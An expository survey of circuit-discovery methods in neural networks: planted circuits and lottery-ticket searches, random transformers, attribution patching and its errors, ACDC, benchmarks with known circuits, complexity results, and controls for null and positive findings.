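SynFlow had the best result, on Circle, where it pruned the network to the size of the planted circuit in ten rounds. But the remaining weights needed training. The planted circuit works without training, so SynFlow must have kept a different set of about the same number of weights.

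A common cause of failure was layer collapse, in which a method removes every weight in one layer and cuts the input off from the output. Requiring GraSP to keep the same share of weights in each layer did not restore the connection. Neither removing the noise from the Circle data nor making the network ten times as wide helped much. In networks with only three layers, no method that pruned in a single step succeeded on any task.

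### A path of positive weights

The ReLU task is so simple that the circuit needs no planting. One neuron per layer is enough, and any path from input to output works if all its weights are positive, up to a constant factor that rescaling removes. Each random weight is positive with probability ½, so a random path through L layers is correct with probability 0.5ᴸ. For five layers this is 1 in 32. (Fischer and Burkholz also set the biases along one such path to zero, because some of the methods can't switch off biases.)

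With 100 neurons in each of the four hidden layers, there are 100 million paths, of which about three million are correct. At least one correct path almost certainly exists. We can find one by following positive weights from the input to a neuron in the third hidden layer, then looking for a neuron in the fourth that has positive weights connecting it to both that neuron and the output. Each neuron in the fourth layer has a one in four chance of qualifying, so the chance that none of the 100 does is about 3 in ten trillion.

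The smallest solution therefore keeps five of the network's 30,200 weights. The best result in the experiments kept about 3,000 and required training them.

Random pruning is extremely unlikely to find the smallest solution because it chooses individual weights, and five weights picked at random from 30,200 form a path less than once in a trillion attempts. Fischer and Burkholz say that even random pruning has a considerable chance of finding this solution. That would be true if it chose whole paths, since solutions are common among them. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on whether it chooses weights or whole paths.

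### Why the limit looks algorithmic

On image tasks too, edge-popup does best when it keeps about half of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that this is because more masks keep half the weights than any other share. But the largest group of masks need not contain the best one. Another possibility is that random networks contain no good strong tickets that keep far fewer weights.

To test this, Fischer and Burkholz used SynFlow to find a weak ticket with 1% of the weights of VGG16, an image network. They trained that ticket on small photographs and planted the trained weights in a randomly initialized VGG16. Edge-popup failed to recover the planted circuit, even though the network contained an accurate mask with 1% of the weights. Fischer and Burkholz conclude that the limit is likely to be "algorithmic rather than fundamental".

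The experiment shows that edge-popup would miss such a circuit if one were there, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary random VGG16 contains one. Each unit in the later layers has 4,608 incoming weights, and 1% of those is 46. At a tolerance of 0.1, a random unit matches a given target with 46 weights with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. A different mask might compute the same function, but the matching proof gives no reason to expect one. The ReLU task is better evidence for an algorithmic limit, because the small circuit exists there without being planted and a simple procedure finds it.

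### Genetic search for masks

Edge-popup's gradient is an approximation, so a search without gradients might do better. *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (Altmann, Schönberger et al., 2024) applied genetic search to masks instead of weights. The search kept a population of 100 masks, combined the more accurate ones, flipped single entries at random, and, when masks were equally accurate, preferred the smaller ones. It beat edge-popup on two simple two-class tasks but reached only about 54% accuracy on images of the ten digits.

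A follow-up, *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues, 2025), ranked the masks by loss instead of accuracy. Accuracy on the ten digits rose to 94.0% with a network of the same size. Many masks had been getting the right answer by a tiny margin, which accuracy does not penalise, so much of the earlier failure came from the objective. Edge-popup still did better on this task, with 97.0%, and ordinary training reached 98.1%.

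The genetic search also stopped far from the smallest mask, and its final masks kept nearly half of the weights. Schönberger and colleagues then went through each mask once and switched off every weight whose removal did not lower accuracy. This left about 2% of the weights for two digits and reduced the share kept for ten digits by about 25 percentage points.

One failure in these experiments probably reflects a limit on what the network could represent, not a failure of search. On a task with two concentric rings, edge-popup stayed at 50%, which is chance, with the starting weights that Ramanujan and colleagues had recommended, but it worked with others. Schönberger and colleagues leave the cause open. The failing networks apparently had no biases, and in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies every output by the same number. The largest output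 therefore stays the largest, so the network must put all points in the same direction from the centre in the same class, and no mask can separate the rings.

### How many weights to keep in each layer

Edge-popup requires setting in advance what share of the weights to keep in each layer, and the existence proofs do not give these shares. Even a network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million possible combinations of shares. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) finds the shares as part of the search.

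Their method gives each layer twice as many scores as weights, so half the scores belong to no weight. It keeps only the weights whose scores are in the top half of the combined list. Suppose four weights have scores 9, 4, 3 and 1, and the four extra scores are 8, 7, 5 and 2. The top half is 9, 8, 7 and 5, so only the first weight stays. If training raises the second weight's score from 4 to 6, it displaces the 5 and two weights stay. The method can now produce any mask, though gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

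Christopherson and colleagues report large gains for double-scoring over edge-popup on images of clothing (FashionMNIST), but their masks kept more weights than specified. In one comparison, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy with 19% of the weights, while edge-popup reached 77.7% with 10%. The next table compares the two methods at equal size.

| Images | Weights kept | Double-scoring | Edge-popup |
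|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 10% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16% | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 9% | 41.8% | 42.8% |

The gains disappeared when the team trimmed a larger double-scoring mask to exactly 10% of the weights. It scored 70.2%, against 73.9% for edge-popup. The method's advantage is that it avoids searching for the right share of weights to keep. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% across the settings that Christopherson and colleagues tried.

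*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), for example, replaces the yes-or-no choice for each weight with a smooth one. But the gap that Fischer and Burkholz found has probably not closed. At equal size, double-scoring finds masks no better than those of the 2019 method. The best mask for these image tasks is unknown, so we cannot tell from them how far either method falls short of it. We could measure that shortfall by running the newer searches on the planted circuits.

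### Random transformers

A search can also leave every internal weight unchanged and look for a way to encode the inputs and read the outputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the middle layers of 2-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the vectors that represent the input symbols and positions, and the final layer that produces the answer.

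| Task | Random middle layers, width 1,024 | Random middle layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that goes with a label | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks solved all four tasks, and for modular addition the learned input vectors lay on circles, as in many fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the abilities were already present before training. But the networks' performance also depends substantially on the trained parts. When only the final layer was trained, test accuracy on modular addition was 0.4%.

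The random layers also have limits. When memorising arbitrary pairs, a network with random middle layers got 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. Zhong and Andreas then trained the input and output layers to imitate other small random transformers. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

They explain both the successes and the limits by "subspace selection". The learned encoding steers the computation into a few directions in the space of internal vectors, where the random layers happen to do something useful. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first layer, but the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%. Because the computation is spread across the whole network, a mask that keeps only a few neurons would not capture it.

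*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) removes even the trained input and output layers. It proves that a suitable prompt can make a completely random transformer compute a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on nearby ones.

### Planted and natural circuits

In some respects the planted circuits behave like real ones. On ordinary image data, as with the planted circuits, single-round pruning breaks down when about 1% of the weights remain, and edge-popup does best when about half remain. Fischer and Burkholz take this as a sign that their tasks are realistically difficult.

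But a planted circuit is a small set of weights that works with all the other weights turned off, and training often produces something else. Newgas's networks computed the AND of every pair of inputs using neurons that were each connected to every input, and the random transformers spread their computation over nearly all their neurons. A search that recovers every planted circuit could still find nothing in such a network, because no small set of weights would work on its own.

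Planting may also leave traces. Fischer and Burkholz matched the sizes of the planted weights to their surroundings, but the Circle circuit contains pairs of neurons with exactly opposite weights, which are unlikely to arise by chance. A search that exploited such patterns would do better on planted circuits than on natural ones. The methods Fischer and Burkholz tested failed despite these patterns, so the failures are more informative than a success would have been.

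Random and trained networks also differ in the weights outside the circuit. In a random network, these weights add noise, and the circuit works only after the search has switched most of them off. A trained network already works with all its weights active, and those outside the circuit may support or duplicate it. Networks trained to contain a known circuit, like those in *InterpBench*, are closer to ordinary trained networks in this respect.

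## Searching trained networks for circuits: misses and false finds

Most circuit searches in trained language models start from pairs of prompts. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should predict "Juana". If the second sentence begins with "Juana" instead, it should predict "Kristi". Wang and colleagues found the two-step circuit with activation patching, which replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output on the other prompt and checks whether the prediction changes. This takes a separate run for each component, which is slow in a large model, so many searches use gradients instead.

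### Three searches that use gradients

Attribution patching takes a trained network, pairs of prompts, and a score M, such as how strongly the network prefers the right name. Suppose a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a + δ on the second. Patching changes the score by M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates this change from the slope at a:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

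One backward pass gives the slope for every component. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace thousands of patching runs. Researchers then rank the components, or the connections between them, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

Edge pruning takes the same network and prompts, freezes the weights, and learns a mask over the connections. The mask gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its signal comes from the original prompt, with the rest coming from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full network's, with a penalty for keeping connections. The result is the set of connections whose numbers end up near 1. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair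 and colleagues (2025) describe edge pruning as more faithful than attribution patching but needing much more computation. They used attribution patching to narrow the search and edge pruning to finish it, which was 46% faster than the methods they compared it with.

Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a task with four inputs, where the network must say whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. One proposed algorithm first works out whether x₁ equals x₂. The search takes the network, this algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions that should hold the intermediate value. It then repeats these steps:

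1. Rotate the layer's activations and replace the chosen dimensions with those from a second input.
2. Rotate back and let the network finish.
3. Compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same replacement, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent.

For example, if only the left pair is equal, the answer is "no". Replacing the left value with one from an input whose left pair is unequal changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", and the network's answer should change too. The search produces a rotation and its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

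### Where the slope misleads

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes in proportion to the activation, and attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head reads from two positions, and its attention score for the first is higher by 10. The first position then gets 99.995% of the attention. If patching changes the difference to −10, almost all the attention moves to the second position, so the first one's share changes by about −1. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.000045, so attribution patching estimates a change of −20 × 0.000045, or −0.0009. Because the attention is saturated, a ranking based on this slope would miss the head.

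Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two activations. Using the slopes at differences of 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6 gives an estimate of −0.86. *AtP* (2024) instead recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. It also randomly drops parts of the backward pass to help detect components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the estimate.

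Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of this error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. They add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the score. In the attention example, the curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the term barely helps and the new estimate is only −0.01. Splitting the change into smaller steps works better, as the table shows for four of the combinations.

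| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated words ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit of 20 heads would omit it. The correction moved it up to 12th. The errors can also make a whole search fail. *Failure by Interference* (2025) found no reasonably faithful circuit for closing parentheses using faster approximations such as attribution patching, so it returned to activation patching.

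Exact patching can miss a circuit too. If either of two heads is enough to do a job, replacing just one changes nothing. Both heads then score zero, and a search that drops low-scoring heads loses both. ACDC, a widely used method which doesn't use gradients, avoids this by removing connections one at a time and testing each removal on what remains. Once the first head is gone, removing the second would change the output, so ACDC keeps it.

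But the result then depends on the order in which the search tests components. Suppose head C can do a job alone, and heads A and B can do it together. A search that tests C first removes it, because A and B can still do the job, and then has to keep both of them. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that a greedy search of this kind often failed to find small circuits because early removals trapped it in a local optimum.

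### Tests on known circuits

*InterpBench* provides 86 small trained transformers for testing, with known circuits, most of them based on compiled programs. Training involved swapping activations between inputs. A swap inside the circuit had to change the answer as the program predicts, and a swap outside it had to leave the answer unchanged.

They compared five search methods on 16 of these models. Each search's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. The table shows the chance that a random ACDC result scores higher than a random result from the other method.

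| Method compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Learned mask over components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Learned mask over connections | 54% | 0.03 |

The poor result for plain attribution patching may partly reflect how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right answer. Using integrated gradients closed most of the gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method similar to integrated gradients also did best on average on MIB, a 2025 benchmark.

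Even a perfect search can miss the right circuit if it scores circuits badly. The usual score is faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is replaced with other signals. When *InterpBench* used average activations as the replacement, the true circuits' accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and was zero on one of the two tasks with numerical answers. A search that required high faithfulness under this replacement would have rejected some of the true circuits.

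Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness scores without running a search. They took known circuits for 14 tasks and swapped some components for others to make alternative circuits of the same size. They then checked, for pairs of these alternatives, whether the circuit with the higher score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. When the scores were computed with replacement signals from other prompts, the higher-scoring circuit matched less often in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. For circuits returned by four search methods on language-model tasks, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs.

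Replacing signals with zeros worked much worse. On a task about comparing years, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, with an average accuracy loss of 26 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat biased against zeros, because the accuracy test itself used signals from other prompts. When the score used them too, the average loss on the four language-model tasks was only 1 to 4 points. A better optimiser would not remove these losses, because they come from the score ranking the wrong circuit higher.

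### Which versions of the problem are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how the difficulty of finding a circuit grows with network size. They prove their results for ordinary layered networks without attention, treating each neuron as a separate part.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that alone give the network's answer on one input | NP-complete |
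| Find at most u neurons that do so on every input | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the answer on one input | NP-complete |
| Count the circuits that give the network's answer on one input | #P-complete |
| Find a circuit that works on one input, and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time |

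For an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For the second problem in the table, even checking is hard, because the circuit has to work on every possible input. The search is hard even for small circuits. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons out of 1,000, and Adolfi and colleagues prove results that make a general shortcut unlikely. They also rule out several kinds of approximation.

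The fifth problem is tractable because a binary search can solve it. If we remove the neurons one by one in any fixed order, some single removal must break a working circuit, because the full network gives the right answer and we can assume that the empty one does not. The search finds such a removal in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit just before that removal may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, but it works, and we know one neuron that it needs.

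These results describe the worst case. A hardness proof typically builds special networks that encode a known hard problem, and trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. The NP-complete versions also translate into logical satisfiability problems, and existing programs often solve large practical problems of that kind. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that circuits in trained networks are not easy to find. But that evidence comes largely from searches that returned unfaithful or oversized circuits, and weak methods or misleading scores could also explain those failures.

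### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate their circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the parity of two bits. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave every answer correctly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

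One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose it computes x₁ + 2x₂. Its values on the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To read it as a gate, we have to choose a threshold between "off" and "on". A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, one between 1 and 2 makes it a copy of x₂, and one between 2 and 3 makes it an AND gate. We have similar choices for later neurons, so the number of interpretations multiplies.

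Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match their intermediate values to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In networks trained on a single logic gate, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had just one.

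Two input bits constrain an explanation very little, so these counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. The number of explanations fell when the same network had to compute up to four gates at once. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Circuits with different connections can implement the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits differed, but connections found only with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The similarity is probably real, because the same procedure detected the difference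 when the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules in different components.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, so it can only find values that lie along straight directions in the activations. Networks may store information in more complicated ways, so a natural extension is to allow any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limits on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. The activations then identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore look up what the algorithm would compute and choose activations that produce the required answer, so the test attributes the map's computation to the network.

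They also trained such maps on networks that could not do the task. On the equality task, a flexible map reached more than 80% interchange accuracy with an untrained network. On the names task, it reached 100% with untrained Pythia models of every size tested. Rotations did much worse on an untrained model and improved as the model learned the task. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so restricting the map does not fully remove the problem.

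The flexible maps also failed to find one proposed algorithm for the equality task, which keeps a copy of x₁ until the final step. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% whichever map the researchers used. Further experiments suggested that the network did store x₁ but the map was too small to extract it, so the null result came from a limit on what the search tool could represent.

A swap test can also give a false find without any map, as the three-bit parity networks show. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores the number of 1s in the hidden layer and then checks whether it is odd. If we replace the counting network's entire hidden layer with the one from another input, it outputs the other input's parity, as the algorithm predicts. The lookup table does the same, so it also scores 100%, even though it doesn't store the count. Its hidden units are all zero on both 000 and 110, so they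 are the same for a count of 0 as for a count of 2. Trying to read the count from the hidden layer would show this difference between the two networks.

### What null and positive results support

A null result shows that one search, using a particular score and choice of parts, found no working circuit. It is better evidence that the circuit is absent if the same search finds known circuits in similar networks. Researchers can also check the components that the search rejected. *AtP* patches random groups of them to put a statistical limit on the size of the effects the search may have missed. A simpler version patches randomly chosen components one at a time. If 100 of them have no effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rejected components have one. In a network with 10,000 components, almost 300 could still have an effect, and individual tests would miss components that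 compensate for each other.

A positive result shows that some set of parts is enough to reproduce the behaviour under a particular kind of replacement. The following controls can support stronger claims:

- **Random networks.** If the same search does equally well on untrained weights, the result says little about what training produced. This control exposes the flexible alignment maps.
- **Held-out inputs and interventions.** When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with some names and tested it with others, its interchange accuracy was low. A match that reflects the network's own computation should carry over.
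- **Necessity.** Replacing the circuit's own signals should destroy the behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) reports that its circuits pass this test, as well as a test of whether they are specific to the behaviour.
- **Changes to the search.** According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts can change the discovered circuit markedly. Using a different replacement signal can even change which search method looks best, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes.

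To find out whether training formed a particular circuit, researchers can run the same search on a network that solves the task, one that fails, and one with random weights. If the search finds the circuit only in the first, the failed network probably lacks it, at least in that form. If it finds the circuit in all three, the finding may be a product of the search method rather than of training.
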